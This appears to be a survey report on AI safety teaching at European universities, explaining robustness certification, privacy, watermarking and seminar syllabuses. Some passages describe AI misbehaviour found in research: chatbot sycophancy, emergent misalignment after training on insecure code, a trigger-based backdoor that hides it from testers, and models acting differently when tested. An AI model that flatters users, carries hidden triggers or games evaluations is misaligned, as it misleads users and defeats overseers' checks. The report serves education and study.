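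Splitting is exact if continued long enough, but each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so thirty units could produce more than a billion. Combining splitting with good bounds helps because the bounds settle many cases early. Students also learn to write the whole question as a mixed-integer linear programme, in which a yes-or-no variable records whether each ReLU is on, and pass it to a general solver. This method is also exact, but it is slow because the number of possible cases grows in the same way.

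Another option is to train networks that are easier to certify, which the lecture on certified defences covers. In the example, ordinary training would make no correction because it uses only the output of 1.0. Certified training uses the worst-case bound, here the 0.6 from the box method, and adjusts the weights until that bound also exceeds 0.7. The network usually loses some accuracy on ordinary inputs as a result.

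### Randomised smoothing

For large networks, even the bounds that are quick to compute become too loose to prove anything. Randomised smoothing uses only the network's outputs. It adds random noise to an image many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent answer. A small change to the original image barely alters the collection of noisy copies, so it cannot much change the share of copies that receive each answer.

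The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The vote provably stays the same for any change to the image smaller than the radius

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. The size of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. If σ is 0.5, the winning label gets 90% and the runner-up 10%, then Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, and R is 0.64.

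One has to estimate p_A from samples, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence, and the number of samples limits the radius. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, one can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 1.23. Ten times as many copies, all with the same label, raise it only to about 1.60. The guarantee also covers only the voting procedure, not the original network, which may still change its answer when the attacker alters a few pixels.

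A radius of 0.64 is small. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 values between 0 and 1, and a change of 0.64 spread evenly over all of them moves each value by less than half a step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. The certificate also covers an attack that concentrates the whole change on a single value. It does not cover rotating the picture by ten degrees, which greatly changes most of the pixels but which no person would regard as an attack.

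### Privacy, watermarks and evaluation

In the privacy part, the attacker wants information about the training data. One lecture is on federated learning, in which participants such as hospitals train a model together and share only their updates to it, so that patient records stay at each hospital. But the updates can reveal the records. For a simple layer that computes w·x + b, the update to w is the input x multiplied by some number, and the update to b is that same number. If a hospital computes an update from one patient's record, anyone who receives it can divide the update to w by the update to b and recover x. Real updates combine many records, which makes this harder but not always impossible.

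Differential privacy is the standard defence with a proof. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one person's record. A randomised training procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

Under differential privacy, adding or removing any one person's data can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. The course also covers membership inference, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a particular person's data was used in training. If the attacker starts with even odds and ε is 1, nothing they learn from the trained model can raise their confidence above 73%. Developers usually achieve differential privacy by limiting how much one record can influence an update and then adding noise to the update, which makes the model worse at learning rare cases.

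Differential privacy protects a person's record in the training data, but private information can still be exposed in other ways. The 2025 programme includes the inference of private attributes with generative models, where a model guesses facts about someone, such as where they live, from what they have written. Differential privacy during training does not prevent this, because the person need never have been in the training data. The same lecture block covers memorisation, the extraction of training data, and how to control the flow of information through an AI agent. The programme also includes prompt injection, in which text that a model reads on someone's behalf contains instructions from a third party.

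Watermarking, a new subject in 2025, also has mathematics that students can check by hand. In a common scheme, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves, "green" and "red", depending on the preceding words, and the model picks green words slightly more often. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the green words. In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 should be green, with a standard deviation of about 7. If 140 are green, the excess is more than five and a half standard deviations, which would happen by chance around once in a hundred million times. The course also covers how watermarks can be removed or forged. Forgery could be the greater nuisance, because it would let someone pass off their own text as a particular company's.

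The lecture on evaluation is the part of the course closest to the concerns of the Paris seminar. A model that has seen a benchmark's questions during training will score well on them whatever its abilities, and a developer may have reasons to hide this. ETH lists both detecting such contamination and evading detection as topics. The programme also connects technical tests with the AI Act. In 2025 it ended with a guest talk on governance by LatticeFlow, which ETH Zurich's *thesis topics* lists among the lab's spin-offs.

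### Other safety teaching at ETH

The other substantial source of safety teaching is Large Language Models, a course in the computer science department taught in 2024 by Ryan Cotterell, Mrinmaya Sachan and Florian Tramèr. The course was running by spring 2023 (ETH Zurich, *Large Language Models, Spring 2023*, 2023) and appears to have run again in 2025, according to a former tutor's page, *Teaching assistant for Large Language Models* (2025). The fullest syllabus is ETH Zurich's *Large Language Models, Spring 2024* (2023), which the lecturers posted before the semester and described as subject to change.

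Cotterell opened with the theory, including a measure-theoretic definition of a language model and the conditions under which a model has some probability of generating text forever. Sachan followed with training and applications. He gave two hours to instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that the Turing Seminar uses to explain how a chatbot can learn flattery. Tramèr taught all of May, for a total of 13 hours: three on security, one on misuse and ethical concerns, two on the life cycle of data, one on failure modes, two on evaluating safety, three on memorisation and privacy, and one on interpretability.

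That is about a third of the lecture time, so Large Language Models has a large safety component but falls short of the half-the-sessions threshold for a safety course. It may still have been the better choice for someone interested in chatbots in 2024, when Reliable and Trustworthy AI had one lecture on them. The final exam covered all the material and counted for half of the grade, so students could not skip Tramèr's part. Assignments made up the other half.

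The pages of two ETH research groups list no course devoted to alignment. This is thin evidence that none exists, because a small seminar elsewhere in the university could easily escape notice. It is clearer that neither of ETH's best-known courses in this area has alignment as its main subject. Together, their latest documented syllabuses cover a good deal about attacks, privacy and testing, but little about whether a model might pursue goals that nobody intended. The exceptions are the two hours that include human feedback and perhaps the hour on failure modes.

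### Robustness and a model's goals

Is certification AI safety at all? Someone who came to the subject through loss of control has good reason to doubt it.

The usual kind of certificate does not guarantee that the network's answer is right. If a network misreads a chest X-ray, a proof that it misreads every nearby image in the same way is still valid. A person also had to choose the value 0.7 for the property in the worked example, and the method would have proved a useless property just as easily.

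A model's goals are harder to verify. One could in principle prove that the CoinRun agent's next move does not change when the pixels change slightly, but the agent would still run past the coin to the wrong place. Nobody knows how to write "this model pursues the goals its developers intended" as an inequality over a network's outputs, and without such a formula there is nothing for DeepPoly or a solver to prove.

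Even the narrower task is difficult for language. A small change in brightness is easy to define, but changing one word of a text can greatly alter its meaning, as with "take two tablets" and "take ten tablets". Researchers can certify that a classifier's answer stays the same under a fixed list of synonym swaps. But a jailbreak may look nothing like the request it replaces, so a guarantee about small variations on ordinary requests would not cover it.

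These objections are correct about the proofs, but they apply much less to the way of thinking that the proofs require. Before students can certify anything, they have to write down what the attacker can see, what the attacker can change and what counts as failure. Claims about chatbot safety are often vague on all three. For example, "the model refuses dangerous requests" could mean that it refuses a list of plainly worded requests, or that nobody who spends a week trying can get around the refusal.

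The ETH course also teaches students to distrust averages. Even if a filter does very well on a benchmark, stopping 99.9% of attempts to get dangerous instructions out of a model, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A real attacker learns from the failures and does better. The relevant number is the worst case over everything the attacker might do, as it was for the two pixels.

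Tramèr's own work is the best evidence that this approach also applies to language models. SPY Lab, his group at ETH, designs attacks that probe a system's worst-case performance to understand and improve its safety. In Foresight Institute's *Florian Tramer*, he describes his work on large language models in the same way and says it aims to reduce long-term threats to users' safety and privacy. People in AI safety evidently count this as part of their field, since MATS, a programme that places new AI safety researchers with mentors, lists him as a mentor in its profile *Florian Tramèr*. Schmidt Sciences, which funds his research on robustness and privacy, listed it under "AI Safety Science" in *Florian Tramèr*, and a later version of that profile has the same text under "Science of Trustworthy AI".

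The analogy has a limit, because the adversary in the ETH course is a person outside the system. With loss of control, the worry is that the model itself behaves well when it detects a test and differently afterwards. Testers can extend worst-case reasoning to that situation, as in the control evaluations that the *AI Safety Atlas* describes, but they can no longer list everything the adversary might do. A capable model with access to a company's code has options that its testers may not have thought of, unlike the attacker in the small network, who had two numbers to choose.

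Robustness certification is a part of AI safety that provides guarantees about a small class of failures, but it is a poor substitute for alignment. Students who want to work on alignment would still benefit from the course, mainly from studying threat models and practising breaking systems.

### EPFL in Lausanne

EPFL, the other federal institute, seems to offer less. EPFL's *Plan d'études Informatique 2025-2026* (2025), which covers its computer science degrees, and *Plan d'études Data Science 2025-2026* (2025), which covers the data science master's, list no course with AI safety or alignment in its title. The nearest options are Ethics and Law of AI (four credits) and Formal Verification (eight credits), which is about proving software correct. An eight-credit course on privacy technologies for computer science students did not run that year.

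Course titles are weak evidence of content, as the security course in Rennes also showed. Foundation Models and Generative AI, a six-credit option in both master's degrees, could well include some safety. The one clear case of alignment as a topic within a course is Training Large Language Models at EPFL. *EE-628- Slides 2025* (2025) lists its five lectures, the last of which is called "Alignment". That lecture came straight after fine-tuning, so it was probably about training a model on people's preferences. It is unclear whether the 2026–27 plans added anything.

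The gap exists even though EPFL has researchers in the field. Robert West, who teaches EPFL's eight-credit Machine Learning course, also heads a lab for which EPFL advertised a postdoctoral position on "AI alignment and safe AI", with topics including mechanistic interpretability. Apart from student-run sessions such as Safe AI Lausanne's *AI Safety Reading Group* (2026), alignment at EPFL is more a research subject than a taught one.

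ETH and EPFL also teach together. ETH-EPFL Summer School's *Reliable ML 2026* (2026) announced a four-day program in Zurich, from 31 August to 3 September, on models that fail when data are noisy or differ from the training data. The settings range from language models to power grids. The program covers reliability in the engineering sense, and it is not clear whether students could earn credit for attending.

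The research project is a more promising route for a master's student at EPFL who wants credit for work on alignment. It is compulsory in both degrees and worth 12 credits, as much as two ordinary optional courses. The student would need a professor willing to supervise the topic and would have to learn the background without a course.

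## Germany: paper-reading seminars and the Tübingen lecture course

German universities teach alignment mainly in seminars, where one or two dozen students take turns presenting research papers. The exception is Tübingen, which added a lecture course on AI safety in summer 2026, with weekly exercises and a written exam.

### Seminars in Saarbrücken

Saarland University in Saarbrücken has the largest known group of these seminars, partly because staff from CISPA, a national research centre for information security in the same city, also teach at the university. In summer 2024, Michael Hahn taught a seminar on aligning language models with human preferences, offered for four or seven credits to students of language technology and computer science. After an introduction by Hahn, twenty students presented papers in pairs over ten weekly sessions.

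The readings began with reinforcement learning from human feedback and some newer alternatives, including constitutional AI, in which a model criticises its own answers against a list of written principles. Later weeks covered the limits of these methods, truthfulness, and whose opinions and moral judgements a model reflects. Two of the ten sessions were on images and simulated environments. One paper for those sessions is about "aligning" perception with language models, which means enabling a model to process images as well as text and has little to do with human intentions. Loss of control was a marginal topic, and *Sleeper Agents*, a study of models trained to misbehave only when they see a certain trigger, was optional reading.

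In the four-credit version, the talk counted for 60% of the grade and written questions for 40%. Each student had to submit a question about the readings by noon each Monday, the day before class. Hahn gave two points for an insightful question, one point if it was superficial and none if it was missing. Over ten weeks, each question was worth about 4% of the grade. In the seven-credit version, the talk counted for 30%, the questions for 20% and a term paper for 50%.

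### A week on flattery and truth

The session on 2 July 2024 covered a problem and a possible remedy. The problem was sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, which Mrinank Sharma and colleagues studied using real chatbots and real raters. The Turing Seminar's faulty-proof example illustrates the same fault, but the share of raters who preferred praise in that example was an assumption.

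"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" (2023) tested five chatbots of the time. The models gave warmer feedback on a piece of writing if the user claimed to like it, and they often backed down from a correct answer when the user asked whether they were sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. The paper also examined comparisons by human raters, of the kind that developers use to train reward models. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply a rater preferred. This supports the view that human feedback teaches flattery, but feedback cannot be the only cause, because one model in the study was already sycophantic before its training on human feedback began.

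The remedy, from Kenneth Li and colleagues, leaves the training alone and adjusts the model while it writes. They used a set of questions about popular misconceptions, with true and false answers to each, and recorded the activity of every attention head, a component that passes information between words. For each head they fitted a simple classifier to tell the activity on true answers from the activity on false ones. Where the classifier worked well, it gave them a direction θ that pointed from "false" towards "true". While the model wrote, they replaced the activity *x* of those heads with

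x + ασθ

Here σ is the usual spread of the activity along θ, and α sets the strength of the push. For Alpaca, an early open chat model, the share of truthful answers on the benchmark rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. If α is too large, the model becomes less helpful, because saying very little is the safest way to avoid saying anything false.

The two presenters had 40 to 60 minutes for both papers and had to leave at least half an hour for discussion. Hahn asked them to present the main evidence for and against each claim, compare the papers and give their own opinion, without showing whole tables of numbers. Comparing these papers takes some thought because Li's questions don't come from a particular user, so there is no one to flatter. An insightful question for the Monday deadline might have been whether a direction found on such questions would also stop a model from giving in when asked "Are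 you sure?"

A student could have tried to answer that in the term paper, an eight-page report on a small experiment. The standard option was to write 25 to 50 prompts that test some aspect of a model's alignment and measure how it responds. Students can learn how to run a test with that few prompts, but they can only roughly estimate how often the model fails. If a model fails on five prompts out of 25, its true failure rate could plausibly be from 7% to 41%. With ten failures out of 50, the plausible range is still 10% to 34%.

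### Later seminars in Saarbrücken

Yupei Du (2025) planned thirteen sessions of *LLM safety* for winter 2025/26, covering a wider range of topics than Hahn's. Four were on alignment: training with human feedback, how easily further training can undo a model's refusals, reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the scoring) and emergent misalignment. The others covered privacy, interpretability, watermarks, attacks and benchmarks. Du described the readings as recent, but most of the papers that students chose to present were at least two years old, and the oldest was from 2017. Only the paper on emergent misalignment came out in 2025, although the suggested readings included several other new papers.

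The grade weights were the same as in Hahn's seminar, but Du graded what students contributed in class, whereas Hahn had graded questions sent in beforehand. Both used a scale from zero to two. Whatever the reason for the change, it makes sense now that a chatbot can write a decent question about a paper in seconds. Students could use AI tools for the term paper if they documented it, but they remained responsible for any invented citation or badly run experiment.

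Yang Zhang's seminar has the broadest title. CISPA's *AI Safety* (2025) describes a seminar on technical, ethical and societal issues, including value alignment, robustness and the governance of powerful AI systems. The description is two paragraphs long, so it is hard to tell how much time each topic gets. Saarland University's *Seminar Assignment Winter 2026/2027* lists the seminar again, with 12 places.

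To get one of those places, students rank the seminars they would accept, and a program then distributes everyone across the department's offerings. The department recommends naming at least three seminars, or five for anyone who urgently needs a place. A student who ranks AI Safety first may still be assigned to another seminar for the winter, such as the one on controlling underwater robots.

Several other seminars on the winter 2026/27 list cover parts of the subject. Robustness in Generative AI, which has 12 places, covers jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucinations. A seminar on groups of interacting language models, also with 12 places, includes risks and safety as one of its four areas. Another, with 20 places, covers human oversight of AI, but mainly how to make overseeing a machine a satisfying job. Hahn co-teaches a seminar on interpretability and another on the theory of language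 models. It is unclear whether he has repeated the alignment seminar.

In summer 2026, students in CISPA's *Opportunities and Risks of Large Language Models and Foundation Models* were due to give 17 talks on six dates. Thirteen were on sections of one long survey, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*. The other four covered one paper on AI deception and three on prompt injection and defences against it. Dividing up a survey is a sensible compromise, because the talks form a connected account of the field and presenters can follow the references to the original experiments. Although its title doesn't mention safety, the seminar also meets all three conditions for a course on the safety of general-purpose AI.

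### A textbook in Freiburg and pairs in Aachen

The University of Freiburg's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* takes its title and timetable from a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. In winter 2025/26 the organisers, Joschka Boedecker and Shengchao Yan, began with an introductory lecture and a class on how to give a scientific talk. Students then presented the book's eight chapters in order, one per session.

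The first chapter gives an overview of catastrophic risks, the second explains how AI works, and the third covers the safety of a single AI system. Later chapters move from the inside of models to safety engineering, complex systems, machine ethics, collective action problems and governance. A collective action problem arises when, for example, competing companies each cut corners on safety for fear that the others will, though all would prefer that nobody did. Hahn's students in Saarbrücken had no session on this, but they learned far more about how developers train a chatbot.

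A textbook ensures that the class covers the whole subject in a sensible order. It also gives the class one author's view of what the subject is. Presenters have less to criticise in a chapter than in a paper, because a chapter mostly gives results without the experimental detail students need to judge them.

More students wanted to take the seminar than Freiburg could accept. The organisers advised applicants to give it top priority in the registration system and perhaps send an email explaining why a place mattered to them.

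RWTH Aachen has the longest-running German course on the subject found so far. Hoos, Anastacio and Bossek (2022) opened the kickoff meeting of their *Seminar on AI Safety* on 21 October 2022 with pictures that fool a neural network, including a stop sign that it classifies as a 120 km/h speed limit. They assigned each of 11 pairs of students a topic and a paper. Three pairs worked on robustness and verification, four on explaining what a model does, two on privacy and two on bias. One pair had a paper on verifying networks by mixed-integer programming, a method that ETH Zurich also teaches.

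The pairs had until the end of January to investigate their topic and write a report, with a progress update in November. Presenters in a weekly seminar usually get far less time on one topic. This was a month before the release of ChatGPT, and none of the papers was about language models.

For winter 2023/24, RWTH Aachen University announced a block seminar for 20 students on robustness, verification, explainability, bias and privacy. The description in *Safety in AI Seminar, Winter Term 2025/2026* is, surprisingly, almost word for word the same. The organisers assign recently published work, some of which may well cover language models, but the description mentions neither them nor alignment. On that evidence, the seminar resembles the ETH course before 2025, as both are safety courses that need not cover harms from general-purpose models.

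### Nine credits in Bonn

AI Alignment, a course offered in winter 2025/26 by University of Bonn researcher Florian Mai, combines a seminar with a lab and carries nine ECTS credits, according to the *teaching* page of his group, the mAI alignment lab. Students first read and discuss papers every week, then carry out a project on a technical alignment problem and hand in a six-page report. To enrol, they must have taken a course in language processing, reinforcement learning or neural networks.

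Tübingen counts 30 hours of work per credit, so the nine-credit course takes about 270 hours. A six-page report is short for a course of that size, so most of the project time presumably goes into experiments. The course's aims include designing and implementing alignment techniques, which students who only read papers don't have to do. The seven-credit version of the Saarland seminars also includes a project or a long paper, but the three extra credits allow only about 90 hours for it.

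In the previous semester Mai had taught A(G)I Ethics, a four-credit seminar on artificial general intelligence that covered value specification, control, systemic risks and policy. A student who took both courses could have earned 13 credits in safety within a year (about a fifth of a full year's work), compared with 2.5 for the Turing Seminar.

### The lecture course in Tübingen

The University of Tübingen's *AI Safety* (module ML-4509) is worth six credits, or 180 hours, including 60 in class. Jonas Geiping announced its first run for 13 April to 20 July 2026, taught jointly with Sahar Abdelnabi and Maksym Andriushchenko. The course was aimed at master's students in machine learning or computer science. The exercise class met on Mondays from ten to twelve, followed by the lecture at noon. The exercises started a week after the lectures, so each class probably covered the previous week's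 lecture.

The catalogue description begins with how language models and agents fail, covering adversarial robustness, jailbreaks, prompt injections and hallucinations (confident false statements). Students also learn to detect and prevent these failures. The course then turns to alignment, with emergent misalignment, scalable oversight and methods of AI control for increasingly capable systems. The remaining, more practical topics include interpretability, evaluation, watermarks, the detection of AI-generated content, copyright, and predicting what AI will be able to do.

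Much of this material is also taught elsewhere. ETH Zurich teaches adversarial attacks, prompt injection and watermarks, and the *AI Safety Atlas*, the textbook from the Paris course, covers oversight and control. Tübingen covers both sets of topics, and of the German courses it most clearly meets all three conditions. But the course description lists about thirteen topics, and the semester had only fifteen Mondays, one of them a public holiday. The average topic can have had little more than one lecture, which is not much for scalable oversight or interpretability.

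Students complete a project and sit a closed-book exam for their grade. They build or test something for the project, and the exam checks whether they can explain the rest of the course without notes or a chatbot.

### The research groups behind it

All three teachers lead research groups at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a machine learning institute, and much of the syllabus covers their research. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *AI Safety and Alignment* describes Andriushchenko's group as working on technical ways to reduce the risks of general-purpose AI. The group studies the alignment of autonomous agents, evaluations, and how models generalise from their training data. One of its doctoral students is Jeanne Salle, apparently the same person who helped write the *AI Safety Atlas*.

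Andriushchenko was also one of three chapter leads for the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs tragen bei zum International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). He led the material on current and future capabilities, which may explain why the course covers predicting them.

Abdelnabi leads the COMPASS group and co-authored an early paper on prompt injection. Her ELLIS Institute Tübingen page, *Sahar Abdelnabi*, lists prompt injection, multi-agent systems and the robustness of evaluations among her specialities. Geiping heads a group that the Science Media Center calls "Safety- & Efficiency-aligned Learning", and he co-authored the paper behind the green and red words in ETH's lecture on watermarks. Both were among the papers Du's students presented in Saarbrücken, but students in Tübingen could question an author.

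In January 2026 the institute announced a $1,000,000 grant from Coefficient Giving for Andriushchenko's research on AI safety (ELLIS Institute Tübingen, *PI Maksym Andriushchenko awarded funding from Coefficient Giving*, 2026). Coefficient Giving was formerly Open Philanthropy, the foundation credited on the front page of the *Atlas*. Nothing suggests that the grant also pays for the lectures.

### Emergent misalignment

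One of the newest topics in the Tübingen course is emergent misalignment, where training a model to do one narrow bad thing makes it behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues described the effect in early 2025, about a year before the course began.

Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chat model, and trained it further on 6,000 coding examples. In each one, a user asks for help with a program, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about violence, politics or the future of AI. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. Some praised the idea of AI enslaving humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such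 answers.

Two control experiments narrow down the cause. The researchers trained one model on secure code, and it behaved normally. They trained another on the same insecure code, but with examples in which the user said the code was for a computer security class. That model showed almost none of the effect, so insecure code alone is not enough to produce it. The effect seems to depend on what the code implies about an assistant who would hand it over without a warning.

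In another version, the code was insecure only if the user's request contained a particular trigger. The resulting model rarely gave misaligned answers unless the trigger was present, so a developer who tested it without knowing the trigger would have found almost nothing wrong.

Du's session on 21 January 2026 covered *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a later study by Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI that looked for the mechanism. The researchers compared a model's internal activity before and after the bad training using a form of dictionary learning, the technique from the Paris hackathon that breaks a network's activity into features. Several features had become more active. The most influential was one they called a "toxic persona", which responds strongly to the words of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made an ordinary model give misaligned answers, and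 weakening it improved a misaligned model's answers. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour.

A plausible explanation is that a language model learns from its training text to imitate many kinds of character, and that insecure code then serves as evidence that it should play a villain. The agent in CoinRun, the game from the Turing Seminar, also learned something its trainers had not intended, but its mistake stayed within the game. Here, training on insecure code also affects how the model answers questions about politics and personal advice.

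The 20% figure comes from questions that Betley and colleagues chose because the answers were striking. On a broader set of questions that they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often an ordinary user would meet the problem, since few developers would train a model on thousands of programs with hidden security flaws. The easy repair helps only a developer who has noticed the problem.

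The topic suits a course because the experiment is simple to describe and students can repeat it on a small open model. At Harvard, students in the AI safety class wrote a series of weekly blog posts. Chooi, Siwek and Wang covered the topic in the first post, and other students reported their own experiments on how far the effect generalises.

### What each format can teach

A student in a paper-reading seminar has to understand one or two papers well enough to explain them to the class and defend an opinion about them. In the other weeks, they only need to ask a good question or make a good comment, which they can do without being able to apply the method under discussion. A student could get a top grade in Hahn's seminar while misunderstanding how human feedback works, as long as they presented on another topic and nobody asked them about it. In Tübingen, the exercises should reveal such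 a mistake during the semester, and the student may lose marks for it in the exam.

Exams suit some of the material better than the rest. A lecturer can easily set a fair question on the design of Betley's experiment or on why the security-class version matters. Setting one on whether the persona account is correct is much harder, because researchers have only begun to test it and the answer could soon change. Lecturers will be tempted to leave out such questions or to present them as more settled than they are. These questions are the best part of a seminar, because a student can earn a high mark for a good objection to a famous paper.

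The other big difference is size. Every student in a seminar has to present, so the number of sessions limits enrolment. Hahn's seminar had ten sessions with two speakers each, so it was full at twenty students. To teach forty the same way, Saarland would need a second seminar and someone to run it. A lecture course can take more students, although three teachers can supervise only a limited number of projects.

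### Lectures on neighbouring subjects

German universities teach trustworthy AI on a larger scale than alignment. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *Trustworthy AI*, a lecture course on the security, robustness, privacy and safety of AI systems, had three exercise groups in summer 2026, which suggests that it draws many more students than any of the alignment seminars. The University of Hamburg's *Courses Summer Semester 2026* lists a master's lecture with the same title, which has weekly tutorials in two time slots. In Tübingen, the research group Scalable Trustworthy AI taught a lecture course on trustworthy machine learning in winter 2023/24. The course began with how models perform on data unlike their training data, and it had two exam dates.

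These courses count towards a degree, and the one in Duisburg-Essen covers misuse. But their subject is trustworthy AI in the European sense, and it is unclear how much any of them deals with harms from general-purpose models. Chih-Hong Cheng's 2023 seminar on the safety of neural networks at the University of Hildesheim is closer to Aachen's. It is unclear whether the large universities in Munich and Berlin offer courses comparable to those in Tübingen, Bonn or Saarbrücken, so this account of Germany is probably incomplete.

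### Courses that depend on their teachers

The Tübingen course was organised quickly. Andriushchenko joined the ELLIS Institute in September 2025. The Tübingen AI Center's *New Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen* gives October as Abdelnabi's start date, and the first lecture was due in April 2026. Few universities could design a new compulsory course in that time. The Tübingen course depends on these two researchers, as Bonn's alignment course depends on Mai. Hahn's seminar also came from his own interest in language models.

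Such courses can disappear just as quickly. The University of Tübingen gives the module's frequency as "irregular", and in August 2026 its catalogue had the next run as "currently not planned". The course may still return, since it first ran in summer and would not necessarily run in winter, and the university may not have planned the next summer yet. The catalogue lists the lecturers as Gerard Pons-Moll, a Tübingen professor, and "wechselnde Dozenten" (changing lecturers), without naming the three who taught the first run. Pons-Moll is probably the professor formally responsible. The module could therefore outlast its first teachers if the university found others to teach it.

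Finding them could be difficult. Leaders of independent research groups usually have fixed-term contracts, and their careers depend mainly on research. Geiping also taught a seminar in the same semester on making large language models run faster (Geiping, *Teaching*). If one of the three left, the others could perhaps cover the missing lectures, whereas Bonn's course has only one teacher.

The Aachen seminar has run longer, and its leader, Holger Hoos, holds a chair, but its description has the least about general-purpose AI. One seminar is weak evidence that permanent professors' courses cover the topic less. Such a pattern would be plausible, though, because a permanent professor can keep a course going for years without rewriting it, while newly arrived researchers tend to teach what they are working on.

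The uncertainty affects students most when they plan a degree. A master's student who arrived in Tübingen in autumn 2026 to study AI safety could not count on taking the module before graduating. Saarbrücken will probably offer some seminar on the subject in most semesters, because several people there work on it. But the seminar called AI Safety has 12 places, so getting in depends partly on luck.

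## The Netherlands, Spain, Denmark and other countries: electives, short schools and diplomas

In 2025–26, Leiden University's *Seminar Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* covered the same five topics, from robustness to privacy, as Holger Hoos's seminar in Aachen. Hoos has also worked in Leiden, and Leiden held an earlier edition jointly with Aachen. Austria and Sweden have similar electives. Organisers in Spain and Denmark have tried shorter programmes that bring together students from several countries for a few days or months.

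### Dutch electives

Master's students in Leiden work in pairs. Each pair investigates one topic, writes a survey of the research for 80% of the grade and presents it at a closing conference for the other 20%. The course carries six credits, or 168 hours of work. Students should learn to apply formal verification, the kind of proof that ETH Zurich teaches, to a new problem. They should also know the European Commission's seven aspects of trustworthy AI, one of which is technical robustness and safety.

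Utrecht University's *Logics for safe Artificial Intelligence* is the only Dutch course found so far with "safe" in its title. It ran from November 2025 to February 2026 and carried 7.5 credits. It was a main elective in the AI master's and a secondary elective in three other degrees. The title suggests that students learn to state and prove properties of AI systems in formal logic. It is unclear whether they apply this to general-purpose models.

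The University of Amsterdam has taught alignment as part of a course on foundation models. Leonard Bereska, a researcher who taught in the AI master's there, co-lectured the safety section and prepared its material on mechanistic interpretability. Leon Lang covered reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Tim Bakker covered developmental interpretability, which studies how a network's internal structure forms during training.

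A thesis gives an Amsterdam student far more time on the subject than those lectures. The University of Amsterdam's *Study programme* sets aside 24 credits for electives in the second year and 36 for the thesis. At Leiden's rate of hours per credit, the thesis takes about 1,000 hours. In 2024 Bereska was supervising or co-supervising at least six student projects on interpretability, including one on how language models represent truth. As at EPFL, a thesis on the subject depends on finding a willing supervisor.

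In late November 2026, the University of Groningen's *Artificial Intelligence* listed five specialisations for the master's degree, none in safety, though there may be a single elective on the subject. Eindhoven offers Philosophy and Ethics of AI, according to eduXchange, a catalogue of courses open to students from other Dutch universities. The course covers ethical theory and the nature of artificial intelligence. It is unclear whether Amsterdam, Delft or Eindhoven now offers a course dedicated to AI safety.

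Universities are more likely to make a broad course on AI and society compulsory than one on safety. In Lisbon, Iscte's *Programme Structure for 2026/2027* requires every student on the AI master's to take Societal Artificial Intelligence, for six credits. The course reaches students who would never choose a safety elective, but its title doesn't show whether it covers alignment. Tartu's 2023 course on misaligned AI is still the clearest case of a dedicated elective in the smaller countries. It is unclear what universities in Belgium, Italy, Czechia and Poland offer.

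### Shielding in Graz

TU Graz's *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (SS 2026)* had an introduction, six lectures by specialists, and then six sessions of student presentations. The lectures covered monitoring, testing, explanation, fairness, neural network verification, and shielded reinforcement learning. Bettina Könighofer, who runs the course, gave the shielding lecture with Stefan Pranger.

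In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trying actions and collecting rewards, so it may have to crash many times before it learns not to. A shield is a separate program that blocks any action from which the agent could no longer avoid a crash. Suppose a cart is moving at 6 metres per second towards a wall 12 metres away. Its brakes take 2 metres per second off its speed every second, so from speed *v* it needs *v*²/4 metres to stop. The agent chooses an action once a second:

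- If it accelerates to 8 metres per second, it has 5 metres left and needs 16.
- If it keeps its speed, it has 6 metres left and needs 9.
- If it brakes, it has 7 metres left and needs 4.

The shield blocks the first two actions. Further from the wall it would allow all three, and the agent could experiment freely.

The guarantee depends on an accurate description of the cart. If ice halves the braking power, the cart needs 18 metres to stop from its present speed and hits the wall even if it brakes at once. Someone also has to know what to forbid. As with certification, this is much harder for a chatbot, because nobody has an equation for the point after which a conversation can no longer end well.

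Language models came into the course mainly through the students' presentations. Three presentations, given by pairs or individuals, covered hallucinations and guardrails, explainability, and adversarial attacks on language models. The presentation counted for 60 points out of 100 and two earlier discussions of the topic for 40. Students needed at least 15 of those 40 points to pass, so anyone who can present slides but cannot answer questions about them should fail.

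### Security courses in Sweden

The two Swedish courses found so far are about security. Chalmers' *AISec* ran in Gothenburg from March to June 2026, for 7.5 credits and at most 20 students, with priority for doctoral students. It concentrated on generative AI and agents, covering both how to protect them and how attackers and defenders can use them. Students took quizzes and completed two programming labs and a project. The aims included implementing basic safety mechanisms and evaluating an AI system in a controlled setting, so the course would have been useful to students interested in misuse.

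Chalmers awarded credit for the course in an unusual way. For doctoral students, it formally counted as individual reading, which their own examiner had to approve. Master's students registered for Research-oriented Course in Computer Science and Engineering, a general course code that lets teachers offer a new subject without waiting for a new catalogue entry. However, students who had already used that code for another subject could not get credit for this one.

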